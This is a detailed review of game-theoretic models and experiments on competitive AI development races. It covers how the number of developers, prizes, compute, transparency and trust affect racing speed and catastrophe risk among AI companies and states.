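Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how fast N identical developers race through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer has its own growing stock of compute. It always uses 5 per cent for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. Going more slowly delays its arrival at the end of the period but gives safety researchers more time to learn before the most dangerous stages.

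If any developer causes a catastrophe, all of them lose everything. Otherwise each keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize, Π, for commercial leadership. Developers value this payoff less the later they arrive, at a discount rate of r per month. The contest sensitivity, κ, determines how much arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning the prize. Gan sets κ at 7.5 per cent a month, so a developer with a year's head start is 2.5 times as likely to win as a rival.

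Now suppose that all the developers are level and one of them considers arriving a month later. It compares three things:

- Its own models account for 1/N of the industry's danger. If the industry as a whole would avoid an amount of hazard V by slowing down for a month, this developer avoids V/N by slowing down alone.
- It loses r because everything it hopes to receive comes a month later.
- Its chance of winning the prize falls by κ(N − 1)/N². Multiplying by Π and dividing by the Π/N + B that it expects to receive gives a proportional loss of κ(N − 1)Π / [N(Π + NB)].

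The developer accepts the delay if the first amount is at least as large as the other two together. Multiplying everything by N gives the condition

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)Π / (Π + NB)

The right-hand side is what Gan calls the hurdle. With r = 0.25 per cent a month, κ = 7.5 per cent a month and a prize worth three times each developer's business (Π = 3B), it works out as follows:

| Developers | Nr | Prize term | Hurdle | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability in the scenario |
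|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 1.00% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

A common rule that set one research share for everybody would have a hurdle of only 0.25 per cent, because developers who slow down together keep the same chances of winning the prize and count all of the danger. They would then take 69 months, with a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe. (They would also spend just 0.06 per cent of their compute on capability research, which is close to stopping.)

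The probabilities in the last column are outputs of a scenario, and Gan does not present them as estimates of the real danger. He took the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that three racing developers would spend half their compute on capability research, and set κ to match. The row for three developers therefore restates his assumption, and only the rows for two and four developers are predictions of the model.

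In the same calculations, removing one of the three developers lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53 per cent, while keeping all three but halving κ lowers it to 49 per cent. The value of κ would be lower if, for example, customers could easily switch to a better model that came out later, because being early would then matter less. In this scenario, making it easier to switch could improve safety as much as merging two of the developers.

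If arriving early had no effect on who won the prize, the probability would fall to 12 per cent, even though each developer would still ignore most of the danger it created for others. If developers instead counted all the danger from their own research but still competed for the prize, the probability would be 33 per cent. The prize and the hazard externality together explain the fast race, because a developer that counts only a third of the danger is much more easily tempted by the prize.

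### When a new developer brings new danger

The hurdle rises with N in that table partly because Gan divides the danger equally among developers, so each is responsible for a third of it when there are three and a quarter when there are four. A newcomer therefore makes every existing developer's research less dangerous, which seems odd if each is still running the same kind of project.

Gan also models the alternative, in which each developer's research is as dangerous as before and a newcomer adds to the total. The term for discounting and the hazard externality stays at 0.75 per cent however many developers there are. For Π = 3B, the hurdle is 7.5 per cent with two developers, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five. After the third, each newcomer makes the others slightly more willing to wait, because the prize is harder to win and a small head start is less likely to secure it,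 so the share of compute they spend on research can fall. The total danger still rises with each added developer in all the cases Gan calculates, from one developer to five, because there are more sources of it. If four developers each spent 50 per cent of their compute on research, the probability of catastrophe would be 84 per cent instead of 75, and their slightly greater caution offsets only part of that increase.

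*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the economists behind the fixed-pool model, models competitors that each choose how far to loosen the restrictions on their technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown point they destroy everybody, so survival depends only on the loosest restrictions any competitor chooses. The danger is greatest with two competitors and falls with each additional one, provided that none of them values victory more than it fears the catastrophe.

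In Polborn's example with a very decisive contest, the chance of catastrophe falls from 42 per cent with two competitors to 32 per cent with five. The second figure seems too low. The formula behind it ensures only that no competitor gains by becoming slightly more reckless, but with five competitors, one could still gain by becoming much more reckless. Polborn's full condition for an equilibrium, which rules out gains from changes of any size, gives about 38 per cent, so the chance of catastrophe still falls, but by less than half as much.

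When the danger each developer poses is fixed, Gan's term for the prize has the same algebraic form as Polborn's. It is largest with two developers if the prize is worth less than each developer's existing business, and with three if the prize is worth three times as much as that business. Gan and Polborn therefore largely agree about how an extra rival affects the temptation to hurry, but they disagree about the danger it brings. In Gan's model, four careful projects are more dangerous than three because any of them might go wrong independently, whereas in Polborn's they are no more dangerous than one because all the projects would fail at the same unknown point. Polborn's assumption is better if AI systems would become uncontrollable at some level of capability whoever built them, and Gan's is better if the danger comes from each company's own mistakes.

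### Publishing findings and slowing down alone

If every developer in Gan's model immediately publishes everything it learns about making models more capable, they all slow to the pace the common rule would set, even without the rule. They work from the same knowledge and arrive together, so research no longer improves anyone's chance of winning the prize. Each developer's research also advances its rivals' models along with its own. A developer's contribution changes the benefit of earlier arrival and the shared danger in the same proportion, so the developer weighs them as the whole industry would. The hurdle is 0.25 per cent for any number of developers, so concentration no longer predicts speed.

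This is consistent with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information makes races more dangerous, because their teams learn only who is ahead, while Gan's developers receive the knowledge that put the leader there. But complete and immediate publication is an ideal. A developer that publishes three months late keeps a three-month head start, and one that holds back its best results again has a private reason to hurry. Publication would also help foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out.

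A developer that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds every developer. If one of three developers cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, the level set by the common rule, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This fall is 27 per cent of the fall that would occur if the rule bound all three.

Starting from an even race, rivals respond to a small amount of restraint by one developer by slowing down only if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2). With two developers this is always true. With three, the prize has to be worth more than three times each developer's business, and with four, more than eight times. Restraint is therefore more likely to spread when there are few developers, which gives some support to the view that concentration makes coordination easier. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues'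 more optimistic model, rivals should slow down when one firm credibly commits to more safety, and the commitment can leave all of them better off. In both models, developers choose a policy only once, but rivals that can watch each other and respond over time have other ways to sustain restraint.

Requiring more safety work also has a limited effect in Gan's scenario. If each of the three developers had to spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety instead of 5, they would spend the rest on capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 54 per cent. Gan uses this result to argue that the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits but not speed, will not slow the race.

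### Cheaper compute

Jensen and colleagues change the price of compute and leave the number of developers alone. In most of their analysis two developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Each one's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. A disaster costs both of them, and a developer's odds of avoiding one depend on its safety, s:

s = A × (safety compute)^α × (performance)^−θ

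Here A is a constant, α measures how quickly safety improves with compute, and β measures how quickly performance does. If θ is positive, stronger models are harder to make safe.

If a developer doubles the compute it uses for both safety and performance, the extra safety compute multiplies s by 2^α, but the stronger model divides it by 2^(θβ). Safety therefore improves only if α is greater than θβ. If α and β are both 0.5, doubling everything improves the odds of avoiding a disaster by 19 per cent when θ is 0.5 and worsens them by 16 per cent when θ is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues find that the same condition applies to the equilibrium between identical developers, where cheaper compute makes them safer if α is greater than θβ and less safe if α is smaller.

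The answer therefore depends on how the safety and performance of AI models scale with compute, which the number of developers does not affect. There is little evidence on this. Jensen and colleagues cite research in which helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as language models grew, but acknowledge that far less research exists on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does. The cited measurements also come from 2022 chatbots, whose failures were very different from a loss of control over a system that does its own research.

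They also try lowering the price for only one developer. A moderate subsidy can make a disaster more likely, because the other developer cuts corners on safety to keep up. A large enough subsidy leaves the other developer practically unable to compete, so the favoured one can win while also being safe. This fits the earlier distinction between a close race and a long lead: a developer may need to be very far ahead before inequality makes a disaster less likely. But the favoured developer eases off only because performance brings it no reward beyond winning. Jensen and colleagues point out that the result no longer strictly holds if developers want advanced AI sooner for its own sake.

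They could not prove these claims mathematically. Instead, they computed equilibria for many combinations of parameters, and each claim was true in all of them. The claims are therefore fairly reliable for this model, but there may be exceptions. The set of developers in the race is also fixed, so the model cannot show whether cheap compute would attract new rivals.

### Three different changes

People who disagree about whether more developers would be dangerous are often imagining different changes. The table starts from three developers with 100 units of compute each and shows what three such changes would do:

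| Change | Developers | Units each | Total units | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the existing compute among four developers | 4 | 75 | 300 | 2,500 |
| Add a fourth developer with 100 units of its own | 4 | 100 | 400 | 2,500 |
| Double every developer's compute | 3 | 200 | 600 | 3,333 |

Splitting a fixed pool of compute, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do, is the only change that affects concentration alone. Armstrong and colleagues, Polborn and Gan all add a competitor that brings its own resources, which makes the industry larger as well as less concentrated. The HHI is the same in both cases, so an analyst cannot use it to choose which model to apply. Doubling everyone's compute does not change the HHI, but it can raise or lower the risk in two of the models. Something close to such a doubling happened among the five American developers in 2025.

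Gan's formulas can also show what happens when four developers share the compute of three. Each would still spend as much as it could on capability research. With three-quarters as much compute apiece, they would get through the takeoff period in about 16 months. The original three would take 18 months, and four would take 15 if the fourth brought its own compute. Dividing the same compute among four developers would speed up the race by only about half as much as adding a developer with its own compute.

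Doubling the compute of Gan's three developers, on the other hand, would not change the outcome. Each would spend 25 per cent of its compute on capability research instead of 50 and still arrive after 18 months, because in the model a developer neither gains nor loses from using compute to serve customers. A real company short of chips has to divide them between research and paying customers, so more compute would probably speed up its research. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms with scarce resources and find that extra resources always speed up the race.

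### What calibration cannot establish

Calibration means choosing the numbers in a model so that it reproduces certain facts or assumptions. It can show that an explanation is consistent with them, and sometimes that another explanation is too weak. Gan shows that discounting and the hazard externality cannot by themselves make three developers spend half their compute on capability research if doing so carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. But the conclusion depends on the 75 per cent figure. With it, the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the difference between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders in which one can remove the prize and the externality. If the risk at full speed were 25 per cent, the prize would account for 44 per cent. Below about 12 per cent, Gan cannot find any value of κ that makes three developers spend half their compute on capability research.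 The surveys of AI researchers he cites have median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent.

The assumption that delay makes AI safer also comes from the calibration. Gan chose the rate at which safety research reduces danger so that a 12-month pause would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent, again following the AI Futures Project. If safety researchers learned nothing during a delay, slowing down would only prolong the time spent with dangerous systems, so racing developers would not do it and a common rule would not require it.

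Calibrating a model to a developer's behaviour also does not show why the developer behaves that way. OpenAI used about half its compute for research in 2025, which is close to the share Gan assumes. A developer that saw a 75 per cent danger would need a strong reason to fear losing the prize before it put that much compute into research. One that put the danger at 5 per cent would use at least as much even with no prize, because a month's delay would remove only 0.31 per cent of hazard, which is below the no-prize hurdle of 0.75 per cent. An outsider could not tell these two developers apart by how they used their chips, but if a rival left the race, the first would slow down and the second would hardly react.

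## Models of when rivals restrain each other

Developers watch one another for years, and a developer that abandons a shared restraint can expect its rivals to respond. If their response would hurt it enough, keeping the restraint can be the better choice even for a developer that cares only about its own profits.

### The threat of a price war

In the standard example, n companies with the same costs sell an identical product. *Tacit Collusion*, a set of lecture slides by Machado, assumes that any of them could supply the whole market and that they all set their prices at the same time. If they all charge the monopoly price, they split a profit of π equally in each period, so each earns π/n. A company that slightly undercuts the others takes almost all of π for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost permanently, and no company makes a profit again.

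Let δ be the weight that a seller puts on next period's profit compared with this period's. Cooperating for ever is worth

(π/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / [n(1 − δ)]

while undercutting is worth π. Cooperation therefore pays if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

For cooperation to last, δ has to be at least 0.50 with two sellers, 0.67 with three and 0.80 with five. Extra sellers make cooperation harder because each seller has a smaller share to lose but can still take the whole market by undercutting the others. This is probably the clearest formal reason to expect cooperation in a concentrated industry.

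The condition is easy to meet, however, because a period lasts only as long as rivals take to notice and respond. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, five sellers could keep up the monopoly price as long as rivals responded within about two years, and two sellers as long as they responded within about seven. Rivals respond much faster than that in most industries, so the formula gives little reason to expect five patient sellers to behave differently from two. In practice, the required weight may matter even when sellers easily exceed it. In experiments with pairs of sellers, Bruttel found evidence that collusion is less likely when the required weight is higher.

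### When the game may end early

The comparison with AI fails if the contest might be over before anyone can punish a developer that broke ranks. *Repeated play and collusion in an N-firm Bertrand oligopoly* (2015) adds to the pricing game a chance, α, that the market disappears after each period. The condition becomes

δ(1 − α) ≥ 1 − 1/n

Even sellers that care about the future as much as the present (δ = 1) cannot cooperate if α is greater than 1/n, which is 50 per cent for two sellers and 20 per cent for five. A developer that expects the next breakthrough to decide the race is in much the same position. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played once, which weakens the incentive to cooperate.

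But in this example, the sellers' actions don't affect the probability that the market disappears. A decisive lead would indeed let a developer keep its gains and escape punishment, but a catastrophe would take the gains away. If haste makes a catastrophe more likely, the danger gives developers a reason to keep to the agreement, though it also gives them a reason to doubt that breaking it would later be punished.

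Unlike sellers in a price war, developers that punished a rival by racing would endanger themselves and the public, so rivals may not believe the threat. Anyone modeling restraint in AI therefore has to check whether developers would want to carry out the threat.

### Two developers and a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) checks this in a model of two firms. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen at any time while either firm's capability exceeds the threshold, but not otherwise. It would permanently end both firms' profits.

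A firm's profit grows at a rate α when the firm advances its own capability and shrinks at a rate β when its rival advances. Since α is greater than β, both firms' profits rise when they advance together.

Suppose that both firms are level with the threshold. If they pace, they advance at speed g, avoid all danger and increase their profits at a rate of g(α − β). If they race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β but they face a hazard, λ, which is the rate at which disaster arrives. When λ is constant, pacing together is worth more than racing together if

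λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

Below this value, joint pacing cannot last. Either firm can secure at least the racing payoff by racing, whatever the other does.

Now suppose that a firm expects its rival to race no matter what. Slowing from 1 to g costs the firm (1 − g)α in profit growth, because the rival does not slow down in return. If the two are level, the firm does not even reduce the danger by slowing down, since its rival still pushes the frontier forward. A firm that is ahead can avoid the danger for as long as its lead lasts, but this is worthwhile only if

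λ > (1 − g)α

Between the two values, racing and pacing are both equilibria. (For a hazard that rises as capability gets further above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.)

The table shows the results of these formulas with a constant hazard and parameters from one of the paper's illustrations: α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3. The payoffs are relative to each firm's initial rate of profit, and the units of time are arbitrary.

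| Hazard | Payoff if both race | Payoff if both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.400 | racing |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.400 | racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | racing or pacing |
| 1.1 | 0.323 | 0.400 | pacing |

With a hazard of 0.9, each firm would be 16 per cent better off if both paced, but neither can bring this about alone. In the paper's own example, which has the same effective hazard, a leader that waits for a racing rival to catch up and then resumes racing gets 0.340, compared with 0.345 if it races from the start.

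Firms can sustain pacing if each paces as long as both have always paced, and races for ever after any departure. The threat to race is credible when the hazard is at most (1 − g)α, because a firm that expects its rival to race then does best by racing too. Fudenberg and Koh also show that faster safety progress, a greater hazard and more patient firms favour pacing. But cooperation can be unsafe, because for some parameters both firms can do better than pacing by taking turns to advance beyond the safety threshold.

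### The same structure with opposite conduct

In the middle region, the same two firms, with the same technology and the same profits to gain, may either race or pace, because each does what it expects the other to do. If they hold equal shares, the HHI is 5,000 either way. An analyst who knew everything about their compute but nothing about their expectations could not predict which they would do. Wendt argued something close to this about states, but Fudenberg and Koh also specify when it holds.

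When the hazard is constant, the width of the middle region is (1 − g)β. The more a rival's progress hurts a firm's profits, therefore, the wider the range of hazards over which expectations matter. They matter much less outside the region. For example, if the hazard is too low, firms will race even if they trust each other completely. Nobody knows the real hazard, so nobody can tell whether today's developers are in the middle region. The model also has only two firms, so it doesn't show whether a third would make pacing harder.

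The model also doesn't explain how firms come to expect restraint. Farrell writes in *Oligopoly Problem Trigger Strategies and Coordinated Effects* that the findings on repeated games in general concern "sticking to and enforcing, not reaching, a common understanding". Concentration might still help companies reach an understanding, but the model assumes they have already reached one.

Askell and colleagues describe expectations with a single number, p, the probability that a developer gives to its rival's cooperating. Let a be the developer's payoff if both develop responsibly, b if it alone does, c if it cuts corners while its rival is responsible, and d if both cut corners. It should cooperate if

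pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

In an invented example, a developer gets 10 if both it and its rival cooperate (a), 0 if only it cooperates (b), 8 if only its rival does (c) and 4 if neither does (d). Cooperating is then its better choice only if it is more than 67 per cent sure that its rival will cooperate. Askell and colleagues expect a close race to raise c, because a developer gains more by exploiting its rival's restraint when the two are nearly level. If c rises to 9, the developer has to be more than 80 per cent sure. If c exceeds 10, even certainty is not enough, and cooperation depends on repeated interaction, in which the threat of retaliation lowers c and the promise of future cooperation raises a.

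The number of developers can affect p. Suppose that restraint pays off only if every rival cooperates, and that each rival does so independently with a probability of 80 per cent. A developer with one rival can then be 80 per cent sure of cooperation, which is enough in the first example, but a developer with four rivals can be only 41 per cent sure that all of them will cooperate. If the probability for each rival is 95 per cent, a developer with four rivals can be 81 per cent sure, which is also enough. A change in trust can therefore outweigh a large difference in concentration. The number of rivals would also matter less if they all responded to the same law or public warning, since their decisions would no longer be independent.

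### Hidden progress and slow detection

In the setup so far, each firm can see the other's capability, but in practice companies use their best models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, L, between building a model and deploying it. The rival sees the model only when the firm deploys it, which is also when profit and danger begin.

A firm that secretly starts to race gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices. The rival may then race in response, but it cannot close the gap, since neither firm can go faster than 1. A longer lag therefore makes cheating more attractive. In the middle region, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is below a limit. For the parameters in the table, this limit is 0.09 units of time when the hazard is 0.6 and 0.61 when it is 0.9. Firms can tolerate a lag about seven times as long at the higher hazard because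 a firm that cheats must survive to benefit from its lead. Once the hazard reaches 1.0, the upper cutoff, they can sustain pacing however long the lag is.

Firms could therefore benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies as one way to do this. Compute shares would not reflect such a commitment.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a paper from two months earlier, examines trust and detection under different assumptions. A firm that stops can never restart, and disaster can strike only while at least one firm is still advancing. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point at which a firm would stop if its rival's technology stood still. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to more than two firms. The last firm still developing would stop at that point,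 the second-to-last can count on it to do so, and so on back to the first. But if firms are slow enough to learn that a rival has stopped, there is also an equilibrium in which both race until disaster.

They then suppose that each firm suspects the other of being a type that never stops. In a situation so dangerous that both would rather stop immediately, every equilibrium ends in disaster if trust is low. At intermediate trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. At high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection does not always help at intermediate trust, because a firm then loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore remove the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, and a larger improvement can restore it.

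### What a lead does

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a longer lead makes the front-runner safer. But the trailing developer's behaviour may also depend on how far behind it is.

The working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that compete to be the first to use a dangerous technology. Each state's knowledge rises by chance from level 1 to level 3, where the technology becomes perfectly safe. In every period, a state may wait, deploy a version it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build, which has a better chance of winning but is more likely to cause a disaster. A disaster lowers each state's utility by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's utility by e, which represents the states' enmity and is less than 1.

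They compare a tie at level 2 with a race in which one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1. The outcome depends on how much the laggard would hate to lose and how likely its inferior technology is to end the race. If both are low enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither state deploys anything until it is safe. When they are somewhat higher, the laggard waits until it has caught up, so the race is safer than a tie. When both are high, the laggard risks deploying a technology it barely understands. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the laggard can compete with a version it understands better. The leader may also take more risk to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

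A developer with a lead can therefore show restraint mainly when the developer behind has little hope of winning or does not much mind losing. A gap in compute is some evidence of how capable the trailing developer is, but not of how much it minds losing.

Stafford and colleagues restrict these comparisons to the least dangerous equilibrium. In their computations, the safest and most dangerous equilibria differ most when the temptation to cut corners is moderate, because each state then holds back only if it expects the other to. This agrees with the middle region in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In both models, greater danger can also produce more caution, but they have little else in common. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states always use their most powerful versions if each attempt carries less than about a 17 per cent risk of disaster. Above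 about 20 per cent, there is an equilibrium in which neither state deploys anything while one is behind.

In a race between three states, one leader and two laggards is the safest arrangement if enmity is low or the laggards' technology is weak. A three-way tie is safest if enmity is high and the laggards' technology is strong. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safest. No ranking of races by how unequal the competitors are would therefore match their safety in all these cases.

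In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the leader's choice also depends on how far it is above the safety threshold. A leader level with the threshold may slow down and let its rival catch up, if it expects them both to pace afterwards. A leader far above the threshold keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean losing growth for a long time while the danger continued. A developer with a lot of compute could be far ahead of both its rivals and the safety threshold, in which case its lead over its rivals would not make it willing to stop.

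Knowing the size of the gap between them can make rivals more or less restrained. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart, but drastically reduce safety in order to win when they learn they are close. A leader may also be able to trade for restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing, but when being ahead is highly rewarding, whether it prevents a race depends on the size of the gap.

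### Many developers who copy one another

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of 100 developers who race in pairs. They tend to copy whoever earns more, whereas developers in the earlier models calculate the best response to everyone else. Some always follow safety precautions, some never do, and others start safely and then do whatever their opponent did in the previous round. A developer that ignores precautions is s times as fast but has probability p of losing everything in a disaster.

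If the race is long and each round brings in good money, the safe and reciprocating developers take over. In a short race for a huge prize, retaliation has little time to work, and adding the reciprocating developers does not change the conditions under which safety spreads. Two safe developers share the prize equally. One unsafe developer beats a safe one and takes it all, and two unsafe developers share it. Averaging over the two kinds of opponent, safe behaviour spreads if

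1/2 > (1 − p) × s × (1 + 1/2), or p > 1 − 1/(3s)

However, the developers as a group would do better if they all acted safely whenever p is greater than 1 − 1/s. With s = 1.5, this boundary is 33 per cent and the earlier one is 78 per cent. When p is between the two, recklessness spreads even though it makes the developers worse off.

Han and colleagues report that their results also hold for races among more teams, apart from a change in the upper boundary. Repeating the calculation for five teams, and averaging over every possible number of safe rivals, gives

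1/5 > (1 − p) × s × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5)

and the upper boundary rises from 78 to 94 per cent. The lower one stays at 33. With more teams in each race, a safe team wins only if a larger number of others are also safe, so recklessness spreads over a wider range of risks. This supports the view that having fewer developers helps, at least in short races. (Below 33 per cent, Han and colleagues call recklessness the better outcome for the group, but their measure of welfare is the developers' own average payoff and leaves out the public.)

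In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues run the same game on networks, where each developer competes only with its neighbours. Arranging developers in a regular grid changes the results very little. But when a few developers have many connections and most have few, recklessness becomes much less common for almost all combinations of parameters, in both short and long races. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could influence all developers by focusing on the few with many connections.

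Developers in these networks differ in how many rivals they face, not in their share of compute, so the result doesn't show that unequal shares of compute make developers safer. The simulations also have between 100 and 1,024 developers. Five frontier developers that all compete with one another resemble the fully connected population more than the unequal network. The result might apply better to the many smaller companies that imitate the frontier developers.

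### A single project

If one project took over all of a country's frontier development, its leaders would have no domestic rivals to fear. Gan's formula gives such a project a hurdle of 0.25 per cent, the same as for developers under a common rule.

The benefit of a merger could be much smaller if developers can see what their rivals are doing. In one example in *Racing to Ruin*, the hazard is constant and AI makes production cheaper. If each of two firms sees at once when the other stops, they stop after at most 0.588 units of progress. A firm whose rival never gets started would stop after 0.511, so competition takes the technology at most 15 per cent further. If news that a rival has stopped arrives slowly enough, firms in the same model can race until disaster. A merger therefore helps most when developers are secretive, and more transparency might achieve part of the same result without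 one.

A single project would not necessarily take harm to the public into account. Merging developers removes the part of the hazard externality that falls on other developers, but the part that falls on everyone else remains. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm loses only its profits in a disaster, and note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also considered the losses to society. A government project might consider those losses, but its leaders could also put national advantage first.

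A single project could also be less accountable. When there are several developers, a regulator can compare their safety tests, customers can switch, and a researcher who objects to one company's methods can work for another. A single project would remove these checks, and officials who had staked their reputations on it might be slow to stop it. But inspectors would have only one organisation to watch, and its managers could not use a domestic competitor as an excuse for haste. The net effect on accountability depends largely on whether anyone outside the project has the information and authority to halt it.

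Foreign rivals weaken the case further. Suppose there are three domestic developers and one foreign one, all equal. In Gan's formula, merging the three domestic developers lowers the hurdle from 10.6 to 5.0 per cent, rather than to 0.25 per cent, even if the foreign developer becomes no more hostile. It could well become more hostile, since a national project looks more like a bid for strategic dominance than three competing companies do. By Stafford and colleagues' reasoning, a foreign rival that is far behind may give up, but a capable one that dreads losing may deploy systems it does not understand. They caution against trying to manage such races by widening or narrowing the gap between rivals, and think that building institutions that reduce enmity may be more effective. A single project on each side would leave only two parties to negotiate, but they would be governments, which may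 trust each other less than the companies did.

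## Laboratory experiments on racing and cooperation

Economists' models assume that developers calculate correctly and care only about their payoffs. Experiments replace these developers with people who play for real money under similar rules. The experimenter can also set how many rivals each person faces, so Demsetz's objection that successful conduct may itself produce concentration does not apply.

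### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online and asked each to run a company in a technological race. In every round, both choose at the same time between Safe development, which moves a company forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moves it by 1.5. Each also earns a little experimental currency, depending on both choices:

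| Participant's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

A participant earns 1.4 more by choosing Unsafe than by choosing Safe, whatever the rival chooses. If one participant chooses Unsafe and the other chooses Safe, the first earns 2.4 and moves half a step ahead, and the second earns 0.6.

The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it has a 20 per cent chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The participant with more steps then wins 100 units, worth £2, and participants who tie split the prize. But a winner may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe. If the maximum is 60 per cent, for instance, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time has a 30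 per cent chance of losing everything. Both participants face this risk in a tie, but a loser does not.

Each pair had a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The table gives the expected earnings from making the same choice in every round, and the share of participants' choices that were Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Always Safe against always Unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
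|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 56.4% |

If participants had to make one choice for the whole race, Unsafe would be best at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, whatever the rival did. At 60 or 90 per cent, each participant would do best by matching the rival. There would then be two equilibria, one in which both are safe and one in which both are unsafe, like pacing and racing in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

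Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. They preregistered a prediction that participants would make more Safe choices at 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but found practically no difference. Contrary to their expectation, participants' taste for risk, measured with a choice among six gambles, did not predict Unsafe choices.

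People chose Unsafe about 8 percentage points more often when the maximum risk was 10 per cent. This difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.049 after correction for multiple tests), but there are reasons to doubt that the lower risk caused it. Fernández Domingos and Han ran the 10 per cent races later, in a separate wave, and 69 per cent of the participants in that wave were South African, compared with 23 per cent at a maximum risk of 60 per cent and 43 per cent at 90 per cent. The difference was no longer significant when they allowed for nationality, age, sex, attitudes to risk and the dependence between members of a pair.

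People may have ignored the danger, but the rules also greatly reward a small amount of recklessness. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent and a rival who always chooses Safe, a participant who chooses Unsafe just once wins by half a step with a 10 per cent chance of a setback, and can expect about 99 units instead of 59. The share of Unsafe choices is therefore a poor guide to how much danger real developers would accept to win a prize that requires sustained recklessness.

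### Ahead or behind

The more informative results are patterns that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned to test. One is that participants tended to copy their rivals. When a participant had just chosen Safe and was roughly level with the rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe next (the probability of Unsafe divided by the probability of Safe) were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe as they were if the rival had just chosen Safe. A participant who would choose Unsafe half the time after a rival's Safe move would do so about 65 per cent of the time after an Unsafe one.

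The size of this effect is uncertain. In another statistical model, which gives each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, the coefficient is less than half as large and falls just short of significance (p = 0.057).

The paper's title refers to the participants' positions in the race. In the fullest statistical model, the effect of being one step further ahead depends on what happened in the previous round:

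| Previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −26% |
| Only the rival chose Unsafe | −8% |
| Only the participant chose Unsafe | +19% |
| Both chose Unsafe | +23% |

After two Safe moves, participants play more safely when they are ahead and less safely when they are behind. But this effect is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant if the model excludes each participant's first move. After a participant's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect is reversed. A simpler model that does not separate cases by the preceding moves also links being ahead with slightly more Unsafe play. The evidence therefore does not fully support the claim that falling behind drives unsafe development.

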